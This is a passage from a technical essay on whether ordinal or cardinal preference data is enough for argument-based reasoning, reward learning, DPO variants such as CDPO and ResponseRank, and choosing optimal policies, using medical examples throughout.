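If the gap is negative, the claim's score w rises to w + |gap| × (1 − w). If the gap is positive, the score falls to w − gap × w. The system accepts the claim if the final score exceeds 0.5.

Suppose there is one argument on each side, and the judge rates both 0.6. If it prefers the supporting argument in four comparisons out of five, the fitted strengths are 0.8 and 0.2, and averaging gives 0.7 and 0.4. The gap is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so a claim that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.65. (Wadhwa and colleagues give 0.8 for an example with these strengths, but their formula gives 0.65.)

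The comparisons use only the order of the scores, but the averaging and the multiplication use their size. Suppose the supporting arguments have strengths 0.7 and 0.1, and both attacking arguments have strength 0.4. Multiplying one minus each strength gives 0.27 for the supporting arguments and 0.36 for the attacking ones, so the system accepts the claim. If the strongest argument had strength 0.5 instead of 0.7, the supporting product would be 0.45 and the system would reject the claim, even though the four arguments would be in the same order.

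Making the strengths add up to 1 is also a choice, since the comparisons don't determine their total. Two equally good arguments get 0.5 each, while four get 0.25 each, so an argument's strength falls as more arguments are added to the tree. The judge's separate ratings don't shrink, so the average gives a different result.

The main experiments had one argument on each side. If the judge compares them once, the winner gets a fitted strength of 1 and the loser gets 0, so the scores record only their order. Averaging in the separate ratings raised accuracy by about 3% in relative terms, so finer information helped a little, but it came from those ratings rather than the Bradley-Terry scores.

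The system usually did better than a similar tree without comparisons. With the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, asking directly whether the claim was true worked better than the system, at 76.0% against 69.0% on medical claims. A second layer of arguments lowered accuracy for every model and dataset, often to little better than guessing. The tree's main advantage is that a person can inspect and dispute each argument.

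### Letting preferences cancel attacks

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to decide which arguments to accept that ignores their content. He drew each argument as a point and each objection as an arrow from the attacking argument to its target. A cautious reader accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments those attack, and repeats this with the arguments that are left.

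For the patient with low blood pressure, take two arguments:

- P: "The pressure is low, so give fluids."
- L: "The lungs are filling, so do not."

The two arguments have contradictory conclusions, so each attacks the other. A cautious reader accepts neither, while a bolder reader could accept either one alone, though the diagram gives no reason to choose one over the other.

In work published from 1998, Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol added preferences between arguments. An attack succeeds unless the judge strictly prefers the target to the attacker.

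| The judge's opinion | P's attack on L | L's attack on P | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is stronger | Fails | Succeeds | Accept L, withhold fluids |
| P is stronger | Succeeds | Fails | Accept P, give fluids |
| They are equally strong | Succeeds | Succeeds | Undecided |
| She can't compare them | Succeeds | Succeeds | Undecided |

The method needs neither scores nor a weak ordering, because the judge may leave some arguments uncompared. However, it needs comparisons between arguments that rely on different evidence, and the sepsis judge never makes these. P relies on the blood pressure and L on the lungs, so an ordering of treatments for fixed evidence doesn't determine which argument is stronger.

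The method can't represent the combined weight of several weak objections. If the doctor prefers P to each of three objections, all three attacks fail and P stands, and the same would happen however many such objections there were. In Wadhwa and colleagues' formula, a supporting argument of strength 0.6 outweighs two attacks of strength 0.3 but not three. Someone using preferences alone would have to combine the three objections into one argument and ask the doctor to compare it with P.

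Deleting attacks can also produce contradictions. Suppose someone records that L attacks P but not that P attacks L. If the judge prefers P, deleting L's attack leaves no attacks, so the reader accepts both "give fluids" and "do not". Amgoud and Srdjan Vesic later proposed reversing such an attack instead of deleting it, so that P defeats L.

Amgoud and Cayrol assume that preferences are transitive. If three arguments all attack one another and the judge's preferences among them form a cycle, the successful attacks also form a cycle and the cautious reader accepts none of the three. Equal Bradley-Terry scores would also leave the choice open, but unlike the diagram of successful attacks, they would not show the cycle.

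### Values and audiences

Trevor Bench-Capon's value-based version, published in 2003, derives the preferences from the value that each argument promotes. An audience is an ordering of these values, and an attack fails if the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's.

Suppose argument P promotes circulation and argument L promotes breathing. A doctor who ranks circulation first accepts P, and one who ranks breathing first accepts L. Both reason correctly from the same arguments, and the framework shows that they differ in how they rank the two values. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the two doctors' answers would be equal for P and L.

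If we add a third argument, X, "The shadow on the scan is an old scar, so the lungs are not filling," it attacks L. Bench-Capon suggests treating truth as a value that every audience ranks highest, so X defeats L. Both doctors now reject L and accept P. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, as with P here, and subjectively acceptable if at least one does.

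An ordering of values can't represent trade-offs between them. If a doctor ranks breathing above circulation, an argument about slight breathlessness defeats one about imminent collapse. Ranking treatments by survival and using comfort only to break ties has the same problem. The framework also treats all arguments for the same value as equally strong, so attacks between them always succeed.

### Ranking arguments by the attacks on them

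Dung's method only sorts arguments into accepted, rejected and undecided. A ranking-based semantics, which Amgoud and Jonathan Ben-Naim set out in 2013, uses the same diagram to produce a weak ordering of all the arguments, from most to least acceptable, without a judge.

One way to obtain the ordering is a formula that Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter published in 2001:

strength = 1 / (1 + the sum of the attackers' strengths)

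An argument that nothing attacks has strength 1. If P and L are the only arguments and attack each other, they tie at 0.62. If X then attacks L, the strengths are 1 for X, 0.73 for P and 0.37 for L, so the order is X, P, L. The numbers are used only to find the order and don't measure anyone's opinion.

Different methods can produce different orders from the same diagram, though. Suppose argument M has one objection, which nobody has answered, and argument N has two, both answered. Dung's cautious reader accepts N and rejects M. Besnard and Hunter's formula gives both a strength of 0.5. One of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's methods counts objections first and uses the replies only to break ties, so it ranks M above N. Choosing a method therefore requires deciding whether the number of objections matters more than their quality.

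The basic versions ignore the content of arguments, so a foolish objection counts as much as a serious one. Later versions give each argument a starting weight, so the size of scores matters again.

### What each approach can represent

| Approach | What it needs | What it can represent | What it can't represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores | Comparisons of arguments | How often one argument beats another | Which argument answers which, or cycles of preference |
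| Tree with fitted strengths | Comparisons, ratings and a tree of arguments | Weak arguments adding up, and degrees of support for a claim | A judge who can't compare two arguments |
| Preference-based framework | Attacks, and preferences between conflicting arguments | Arguments that the judge can't compare | How much stronger one argument is, or weak arguments adding up |
| Value-based framework | Attacks, a value for each argument, and an ordering of values | Reasonable disagreement between audiences | Trade-offs between values |
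| Ranking-based semantics | Attacks only | Degrees of acceptability | The judge's own opinion of an argument |

A developer can combine the approaches by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to a judge's comparisons and then using only the order of the scores to decide which attacks succeed. Under Amgoud and Cayrol's rule, a gap of 0.05 between P and L would then have the same effect as a gap of 5, although the smaller gap could easily be noise. Hu dealt with a similar problem by treating the judge's grades as tied when they differed by half a point or less.

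Such ties may not fit a weak ordering, but Amgoud and Cayrol's rule still works, because the developer can treat arguments with nearly equal scores as ones the judge can't compare. Both attacks then succeed, and the choice between P and L stays open until somebody offers another argument, such as the old scar on the scan.

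## Where the size of a preference matters

Deciding which of two conflicting arguments wins requires only their order, and so does picking the best treatment for a patient whose condition the doctor already knows. Other uses of the scores depend on the distances between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Many reward functions may fit a judge's answers equally well, and this ambiguity is harmless if they all lead to the same result in the intended use. If the judge has supplied only an ordering, we can therefore check whether any change to the scores that keeps their order changes the result.

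### Gambles and sums over time

Choosing between a treatment that usually cures but sometimes kills and a safe drug with mediocre results is like choosing between the coin flip for A or D and a certain B. A ranking of the outcomes doesn't settle the choice, but von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities would.

Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over the steps of a task, which creates the same difficulty even when outcomes are certain. Suppose a doctor ranks a patient's days as good, fair or bad. One treatment leads to a good day and two bad ones, and another leads to three fair days. If good, fair and bad days score 2, 1 and 0, the totals are 2 and 3, so the second treatment is better. If a good day scores 10 instead, the totals are 10 and 3, so the first is better. The doctor could avoid the problem by ranking whole sequences of days, but only if she knows which sequence each treatment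 will lead to. Otherwise each treatment is a gamble over sequences. The sepsis study also had to set the value of a won debate relative to that of a life.

Adding up win probabilities instead of scores can favour a different policy, as it does in Nash learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) proposes recovering the score differences from the judge's choices and optimising those differences instead, provided the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

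### Staying close to a starting model

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually maximise its average score minus β times the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the relation between scores and probabilities that DPO uses for this objective. A response's score equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has grown, plus a constant for the prompt. The best policy is therefore

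new probability = starting probability × exp(score / β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

With the penalty, the differences between scores determine how far the policy moves. Without it, the best policy would always give the top response, so an ordering would be enough. The table shows three sets of scores for three responses that start out equally likely, with β = 1. All three sets rank the responses in the same order.

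| Scores | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.9, 2 | 6.6% | 44.4% | 49.0% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 99.98% |

If the responses don't start out equally likely, the order of their scores may not determine which one ends up the most likely. Suppose there are two responses, and the starting model gives the better one only 1% of the time. The new policy gives the better one 2.7% of the time if the scores are 1 and 2, and 98.8% of the time if they are 1 and 10.

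Adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect, because the rescaling removes it. The arbitrary number that the sepsis judge could add for each evidence set would therefore be harmless here. Multiplying the scores does matter. Bradley-Terry scores are in units of the judge's noise, so a consistent judge's scores move the policy further than those of an erratic judge with the same preferences.

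### Two developers who agree on every prompt

Training that improves a language model's answers to some prompts can make its answers to others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with DPO. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with. They prove that comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't always determine which of these tradeoffs are worth making.

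The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for the dose of a medicine and the other for a birthday poem. Model 1 gives the right dose and a clumsy poem, while Model 2 gives a dangerous dose and a good poem. Two developers prefer the right dose to the dangerous one and the good poem to the clumsy one. But the developer who runs a health service prefers Model 1 overall, while the one who sells greeting cards prefers Model 2.

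Both developers give the same result whenever they compare two answers to the same prompt, so collecting more comparisons doesn't distinguish them. Any training method that receives only these comparisons, including reward modeling and DPO, must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

A method fails the theorem's standard if it is wrong in a single case, so the theorem doesn't show how often a method would be wrong in practice. If one model is better on every prompt, the orderings are enough to identify it. The proof also assumes that developers answer without noise, so Whitfill and Slocum need a separate argument against recovering the distances from how often a judge picks each answer.

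The comparisons also lack less than the theorem's term "cardinal feedback" suggests. We could settle the question with an ordinary pairwise comparison, by asking each developer to choose between a right dose with a clumsy poem and a dangerous dose with a good poem. Whitfill and Slocum themselves start from an ordering over whole models. They assume that it satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and show that a model's value is then the sum of its average scores on the individual prompts.

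The scores in that sum are unique up to a constant for each prompt and one multiplier that all prompts share. So a one-point improvement has to be worth the same on the medicine prompt as on the poem prompt, but the answers about the medicine don't need to score higher than the poems.

Independence rules out some preferences a developer might have. Suppose two prompts ask for the same distance in different words, and a developer wants both answers in the same unit but doesn't mind whether it is miles or kilometres. Separate scores for the two prompts can't represent this preference because the value of each answer depends on the other, as it does for the diner who wants variety across two evenings. Independence also fails for a developer who could forgive one dangerous answer but would withdraw the model after two.

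### What choice frequencies leave out

Reward models and DPO use the Bradley-Terry model, which infers the distance between two answers from how often each one wins. Whitfill and Slocum object that winning often isn't the same as being much better. Suppose two answers differ only by an obvious spelling error, while in another pair one answer gives accurate medical advice and the other gives dangerous advice. The better answer wins nearly every time in both pairs, so the model infers about the same distance for each.

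Khorasani and colleagues write down a model in which this problem is explicit. The judge's noise has its own scale q for each prompt, and

P(A beats B) = logistic((u_A − u_B) / q)

Suppose the medical answers are 100 points apart with q = 20, and the answers that differ by a spelling error are 1 point apart with q = 0.2. Both gaps are 5 times the noise, so the better answer wins 99.3% of the time in each pair. The choice probabilities determine only this ratio of gap to noise. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes the same noise everywhere, so it assigns both pairs the same gap, as if the spelling error mattered as much as the medical one. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that DPO and similar methods share this assumption, treating every label as equally decisive whatever the prompt or annotator.

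A weak preference can also hide a large difference in quality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the true difference times the judge's attention to it, plus a default that may favour one answer for other reasons. An even split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that is hard to notice, such as a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph. Collecting more judgments from the same inattentive judges doesn't show which explanation is right.

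If judges notice some differences more easily than others, a Bradley-Terry fit can even rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C the worst, and the difference between B and C is the easiest to notice. Judges prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 52% of the time and B to C 62% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if judges compare each pair 100 times, B has 110 wins and A has 104, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first.

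To measure how much a single choice reveals, Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other. On average, a choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, so these figures may not carry over to reward-model data.

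Whitfill and Slocum add that the usual single comparison per pair can't show how often an answer would win. Their last argument is weaker. They asked people to estimate the strength of their own preferences, and they take the fact that the estimates didn't follow a logistic distribution as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in comparing a single pair, so the gaps between different pairs can have any distribution.

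*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on these scores can still produce useful policies, even though the comparisons only partially determine the rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its predictions and the behaviour it leads to, rather than reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

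### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose measuring the size of a preference in money. A labeler sees two responses to a prompt, picks the better one, and states the most she would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. Economists often use such willingness-to-pay questions to value goods that have no market price. Money has a natural unit that ratings lack, since $5 is worth five times as much as $1 if utility is linear in money, but a rating of 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a rating of 1.

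Labelers also differ in how readily they name large sums, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This puts the labelers on a common scale if their preferences are about equally strong overall. For some of the data, they replaced money with a reference improvement worth 1 and asked labelers to value other improvements relative to it.

They then changed DPO to use the amounts. Their version, Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO), keeps DPO's definition of a response's score but minimises

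(score of the better response − score of the worse response − stated payment)²

CDPO gives a pair with a payment of 5 a target gap five times as large as that of a pair with a payment of 1, whereas IPO uses the same target for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum prove that a reward model trained on enough payments always leads to the best available model. The proof assumes that each payment equals the true difference in value, so the result depends on how well people can state that difference as a payment.

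### How well the payments worked

Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. The labelers reported that naming a price made each judgment only 6% to 10% slower.

Whitfill and Slocum first tested how well a trained model's score differences predicted the payments for new pairs. The squared error was about 56% lower for CDPO than for ordinary DPO. They take this as a sign that the payments contain information a Bradley-Terry model misses. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because DPO was not trained to match the size of the payments, and a model that predicted the average payment for every pair might also have had a lower error than DPO.

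Whitfill and Slocum more directly tested the theorem's claim about choosing between models. They gave labelers two models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each model as a whole. For each prompt, the labelers picked the better response and said how much they would pay for it. They also said which model they preferred overall. If someone would pay $5 for Model 1's answer to one prompt and $1 for Model 2's answer to each of the other two, counting wins favours Model 2, but adding up the payments favours Model 1.

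CDPO favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 92% and DPO in 33%. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when a labeler liked the models equally. This is the best evidence in the study that the payments help with trade-offs between prompts. But the same people supplied the payments and judged the models, so they may have tried to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference.

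Whitfill and Slocum next simulated a judge that measures preference strength perfectly. An existing reward model gave CDPO the exact score difference for every pair but gave DPO only the winner. CDPO's responses earned about 50% more reward on average, and CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The gains shrank when they trained on people's payments, which are much noisier.

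| Test after training on people's judgments | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ordered correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, rated the importance of each difference and sorted the pairs into substance and style. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts.

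CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as Whitfill and Slocum had hoped. But random guessing would order half the pairs correctly, so neither method learned much about which response people prefer. On Arena-Hard, both models lost more than 90% of the time, and a difference of 2.1 percentage points without error bars is weak evidence.

The results also depend heavily on β. With β = 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ordered 65.0% of the held-out pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%. With β = 0.25, both fell to 34.0%, which is much worse than guessing. CDPO did at least as well as DPO at all three values of β, but the results vary so much that it is hard to tell how large its advantage is.

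The labelers only stated what they would pay and never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. Exaggerating every answer equally would be harmless, since only relative sizes matter. But people might exaggerate more about medical advice than about poems, because caring about medical advice seems responsible, and that would distort the trades that the payments are supposed to inform. The payments also came from hired labelers, whereas the theory concerns the developer's preferences.

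Shah and colleagues' results support the older worry that people are bad at giving numbers. Asking labelers how much they would pay for the better response avoids part of this problem, because they still compare two responses side by side and give a number only for the gap. But labelers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small shared sample. Each training pair also had only one labeler, so the training data can't show how much two people's payments for the same improvement differ.

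### Inferring strength from agreement or speed

Annotators may reveal how strong a preference is without giving a number. A fast choice, for instance, may indicate a stronger preference than a slow one. *ResponseRank* trains a reward model on the order of such signals. Because some people choose faster than others, it sorts comparisons into groups, for example by annotator, and uses the signal only to rank the comparisons within each group.

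Suppose an annotator preferred A to B in one second and C to D in three. The method ranks the first comparison above the second, and places a dummy item with a score of 0 below both. Each comparison's score is the gap between its winner and its loser. The method then treats the ranking as a series of choices, each made from the items that remain, and uses Luce's choice axiom to calculate its probability. If the model scores A 1.7 above B and C 0.5 above D, the probability of the ranking is

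exp(1.7) / (exp(1.7) + exp(0.5) + 1) × exp(0.5) / (exp(0.5) + 1) = 0.42

If the gaps were swapped, the probability would be 0.17. Training therefore widens the gap for the quicker choice relative to the gap for the slower one. The dummy item keeps both gaps positive, and with only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry. The method uses only the order of the response times, not the number of seconds, so its distances come from an ordering of gaps.

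The accuracy of a reward model's choices doesn't show whether it has learned how much better one item is than another. *ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson Distance Correlation to measure this. It takes random pairs of items and correlates the size of the true gap in scores with the size of the predicted gap, ignoring which item is better. A value of 1 means the predicted gaps are an increasing linear function of the true ones, and 0 means the model has learned nothing about their sizes. If three items have true scores of 0, 1 and 10, a model that scores them 0, 1 and 2 gets the order right, but its correlation is only 0.59. A model that reversed every preference could still have a correlation of 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The measure also requires the true scores, which researchers know only in simulations.

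In simulations with 50 training comparisons and a judge that made no mistakes, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model had a correlation of 0.53, and *ResponseRank*'s method had 0.67. The method also raised accuracy from 77.7% to 82.1%. In the simulation with the noisiest response times, it raised the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.56.

The 0.53 for the Bradley-Terry model is notable because this judge always picked the better item, so her answers contained only an ordering. The items had 20 numerical attributes, and the network presumably gave similar scores to items with similar attributes, which limits the distances that can fit the answers. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem still holds because it concerns the worst case, but in practice an ordering of many related items can reveal a good deal about distances.

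The researchers then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators compared each pair of responses and marked their preference as clear or slight. They tested the models on RewardBench 2 and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Signal of strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |
| Stated strength (clear or slight) | 53.2% |
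| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random numbers | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |

Agreement helped the method match the Bradley-Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. The gain from stated strength was not statistically significant. Response time did no better than random numbers, possibly because it included time spent writing justifications and filling in other ratings.

The improvement from agreement doesn't answer Whitfill and Slocum's objection. All four annotators would probably notice an obvious spelling error, so their agreement would make fixing it look like a strong preference. Speed has the same problem, because people spot such errors quickly. Agreement also requires four annotators per pair, while the Bradley-Terry model trained on one annotator's answer per pair, so some of the gain may come from having more labels.

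Stated strength is closer to what Whitfill and Slocum want, and Khorasani and colleagues checked whether it predicts how reliable a choice is. It does in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators mark the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. When all the other annotators had picked the same response, the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time if their average strength was at most 1.5, and every time if it was higher. The step from 1 to 2 may still not be worth as much as the step from 2 to 3.

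Khorasani and colleagues also trained language models with these marks, by requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences. With this change alone, a model with 8 billion parameters beat ordinary DPO in 54.8% of 800 comparisons, and one with 1 billion parameters won 50.6%. The larger model's win rate rose to 65.3% when they also corrected for response length and learned a separate scale for each prompt. With the length correction but a fixed scale, it was 56.6%.

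These were single training runs, and a reward model judged the contests. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the learned scale may not measure the judges' noise, since it can also absorb errors from the models they used to fit it. Most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses, which isn't enough to tell a large gap with noisy judges from a small gap with careful ones.

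## Choosing actions from an ordering alone

A doctor who already knows the facts about a patient needs only a ranking of the treatments. Some methods can find this ranking with little effort, but they differ in how well they handle mistakes.

### Counting wins or sorting

Suppose the doctor has 25 treatments to choose from, as in the sepsis study, and never makes a mistake. She can find the best one with 24 comparisons by comparing two treatments, keeping the better one and comparing it with the next. A full ranking takes more comparisons. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the best treatment left in each. It needs at most 94 comparisons for 25 treatments, and roughly n log₂ n for n items. Its advantage over comparing every pair grows with the list. For 1,000 items, there are 499,500 pairs, but merge sort needs at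 most 8,977 comparisons. No other method can do much better in the worst case, because each answer may leave at least half of the remaining rankings possible. Since 25 treatments have about 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings, the doctor may need at least 84 answers.

These shortcuts are fragile when answers contain mistakes. Suppose each answer is wrong 10% of the time. If the best treatment comes first in the list, it has to win 24 comparisons in a row, which happens only 8% of the time. A knockout tournament also takes 24 comparisons, but the best treatment is in at most five of them, so it wins the tournament at least 59% of the time. If the doctor answers each question five times and takes the majority, this rises to about 96%, for at most 120 answers. Repetition helps only if the mistakes are independent, because a doctor who overlooks the same fact every time will keep giving the same wrong answer.

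A single wrong comparison can also put an item far from its correct place in a sorted list. Suppose the doctor inserts a new treatment, better than all the others, into a ranking of 15. She compares it with the 8th and wrongly judges it worse. After that she compares it only with treatments ranked below the 8th, so even though she judges those correctly, it ends up 9th instead of 1st.

Counting wins takes all 300 comparisons, but a wrong answer changes only two totals, by one win each. With 10% mistakes, the best treatment should win 21.6 of its 24 comparisons on average and the second best 20.8. Chance typically moves each total by about 1.5 wins, so the treatment with the most wins is probably one of the best few but not necessarily the best. When every pair meets equally often, counting wins gives the same order as fitting Bradley-Terry scores. Real judges make most of their mistakes on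 close pairs, where a mistake matters little.

Sorting assumes transitivity, so it can miss a cycle. If treatment A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a doctor who starts with A above B and then places C below B gets the ranking A, B, C without comparing A with C. Starting from a different pair would give a different ranking. Counting wins over all three pairs gives each treatment one win, so they tie.

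### Ranking actions in each state

When a patient needs a series of treatments, the value of today's dose depends on what the doctor does tomorrow. Preference-based policy iteration, a method from 2012, handles this by simulating the rest of the treatment.

1. Start with a random policy and a sample of states, such as patients in different conditions.
2. In each state, take two actions. Simulate what happens after each of them if the current policy makes all the later decisions.
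3. Compare the two simulated courses, and repeat this several times. If one action wins significantly more often, record that it is better in that state.
4. Train a model on these records to rank the actions in any state. The new policy picks the top-ranked action.
5. Repeat with the new policy until it stops changing.

The ranking model has a separate classifier for each pair of actions, so 17 actions require 136 classifiers. Each classifier divides one vote between its two actions, and the model ranks actions by their total votes. The earlier method it developed from recorded a state only if one action was significantly better than all the rest, so it learned nothing from a state with two equally good actions and several bad ones. When the tasks were balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley, the earlier method succeeded less often as the number of actions rose from 3 to 17, while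 the ranking method's best success rate hardly changed. Both tasks had ordinary numerical rewards, so the advantage came from using more of the information in each simulation.

A simulation of cancer treatment shows why someone might want to avoid numerical rewards. Each month for six months, the policy chooses a dose of a drug that shrinks the tumour but is toxic. Large tumours and high toxicity both raise the chance of death. An earlier reward function for this simulation used eight scores and four thresholds, including a penalty of 60 points for a death, and the results depended heavily on these choices. The ranking method compares two courses of treatment with a rule instead:

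- If the patient survives only one of them, that course is better.
- If the patient dies in both, the two are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, a course is better when its peak toxicity and final tumour size are both at least as low. If each course is better on one measure, they are incomparable.

After training on 1,000 simulated patients, the method chose doses that led to a lower death rate among 200 new ones than four fixed doses or random doses did. Training did not require anyone to decide how much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour.

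### Comparing whole policies

Another approach, from 2014, compares whole policies instead of ranking actions. In the cancer simulation, a policy is a formula with adjustable weights that calculates the dose from tumour size and toxicity. An evolutionary search tries seven sets of weights at a time, keeps the best three and draws the next seven from the region around them. The search uses only the order of the seven, so comparisons are enough.

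One policy beats another if its simulated patients do better in more than half of the comparisons between their patients, with each incomparable pair counting as half a win for both policies. Since these results can form cycles, the search ranks policies by how many of the others they beat. It simulates more patients only until it can identify the three policies to keep with high confidence. If A, B and C form a cycle and each beats the other four policies, the search keeps all three.

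Over the first 4,000 treatments in the original simulation, the two preference-based methods kept more patients alive than methods trained on the numerical reward. In a version with fewer deaths, they had the highest survival rate but earned no more reward than fixed or random doses. This suggests that the numerical reward was a poor measure of what doctors want. But the result also reflects the comparison rule, which put survival first.

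Even with that rule, counting wins doesn't always protect survival. Suppose 5% of patients die under an aggressive policy and 1% under a cautious one, but every survivor of the aggressive policy has a slightly smaller tumour and slightly lower toxicity. The aggressive policy then wins about 95% of comparisons, although five times as many of its patients die. The simulation probably avoided this problem because tumour size and toxicity determined the risk of death. In general, counting wins trades the risk of death against other outcomes at a rate that nobody chose.

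### When a best policy exists

A doctor could rank the risks directly. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) studies orderings of this kind. A policy, together with the randomness of the world, gives each complete course of events some probability, so it amounts to a lottery over courses of events. The judge has a weak ordering of all such lotteries. A policy is optimal if, from every point that could be reached, it leads to a lottery at least as good as the one any other policy would lead to. The environment's next step can depend on everything that has happened so far.

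A weak ordering is not enough for an optimal policy to exist. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this with a small example, which we can retell with a patient. On each of two days the doctor either gives a drug or doesn't. After the first day a test comes back positive or negative with equal probability, whatever she did. She ranks lotteries by these rules:

- If every course in the lottery starts with no drug and then a positive test, more doses are better.
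- For any other lottery, fewer doses are better.

Any two lotteries are comparable and the ordering is transitive. On the first morning no plan can guarantee a positive test, so the second rule applies, and the best plan is to give no drug on either day. If she follows it and the test is positive, every course still possible starts with no drug and a positive test, so the first rule applies and she should give the drug. There is no optimal policy, because no policy is best both on the first morning and after a positive test.

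The doctor's preferences reverse when she mixes in another possibility. After a positive test she prefers the drug to no drug. If we mix each option with the same chance of a negative test, she prefers no drug. Colaço Carr and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call consistency. If lottery L is at least as good as M, then for any lottery N and any probability p between 0 and 1,

pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N

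Consistency is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence, which also requires the converse. Under it, mixing can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

If a weak ordering is consistent and there are finitely many actions, observations and steps, an optimal policy always exists. The doctor can find it by working backwards, as the agents could in the small debate with three features. For every situation she might face on the last day, she compares the lotteries her actions lead to and picks the best action. On the day before, each action leads to a mixture of situations in which she already knows what she would do, so she compares those mixtures and again picks the best action. She repeats this until she reaches the first day.

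Consistency guarantees that the doctor's policy is optimal. If we replace what any other policy does after a positive test with the best choice the doctor found for that situation, the new choice is at least as good there, so by consistency the whole mixture is at least as good as before. We can do the same for a negative test, and by transitivity the doctor's policy is at least as good as the one we started with. Choosing at random between two actions doesn't help, because a mixture of lotteries is never better than the best of them.

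With two actions and two test results a day, a four-day treatment has 85 situations in which the doctor must choose, so finding the best plan takes 85 comparisons, although there are 32,768 possible plans. The same reasoning gives a test for any proposed policy, which is optimal if, at every point, no change to a single action would improve it when the policy makes all the later choices. For ordinary rewards, this test is the Bellman equation that reinforcement-learning algorithms use, so the idea behind the equation doesn't depend on rewards.

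Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a policy based on only part of a patient's history can be optimal if and only if, at each time, all situations that match on that part share a best action. For example, a policy based only on blood pressure can't be optimal if two patients with the same pressure need different treatments.

### Two goals that no reward function expresses

Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples of goals for which an optimal policy exists even though no reward function represents the ordering. In the first, any lottery that avoids certain unacceptable outcomes is better than any lottery that risks them. Lotteries that avoid these outcomes rank by expected utility, and the rest rank only by the probability of an unacceptable outcome. Their formula gives a risky lottery the score β exp(q), where q is that probability and β is lower than every utility. This works only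 if β is negative, a condition they don't mention. With β = −1 and utilities between 0 and 1, a 1% risk of an unacceptable outcome scores −1.01 and a 2% risk scores −1.02.

This ordering breaks two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Independence fails because full recovery is better than kidney damage, but the two tie at −1.01 if we add a 1% risk of death to both. Continuity fails because no gamble between full recovery and death is exactly as good as certain kidney damage, since the gamble is worse if it carries any risk of death and better if it carries none.

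Because of the tie, if every available treatment carries some risk of death, the doctor's ranking depends only on the size of that risk. Few treatments in intensive care are risk-free, so the quality of recovery would hardly ever affect the ranking.

In the second example, a second goal only breaks ties, as comfort did for the doctor who put survival first. This ordering satisfies independence but not continuity.

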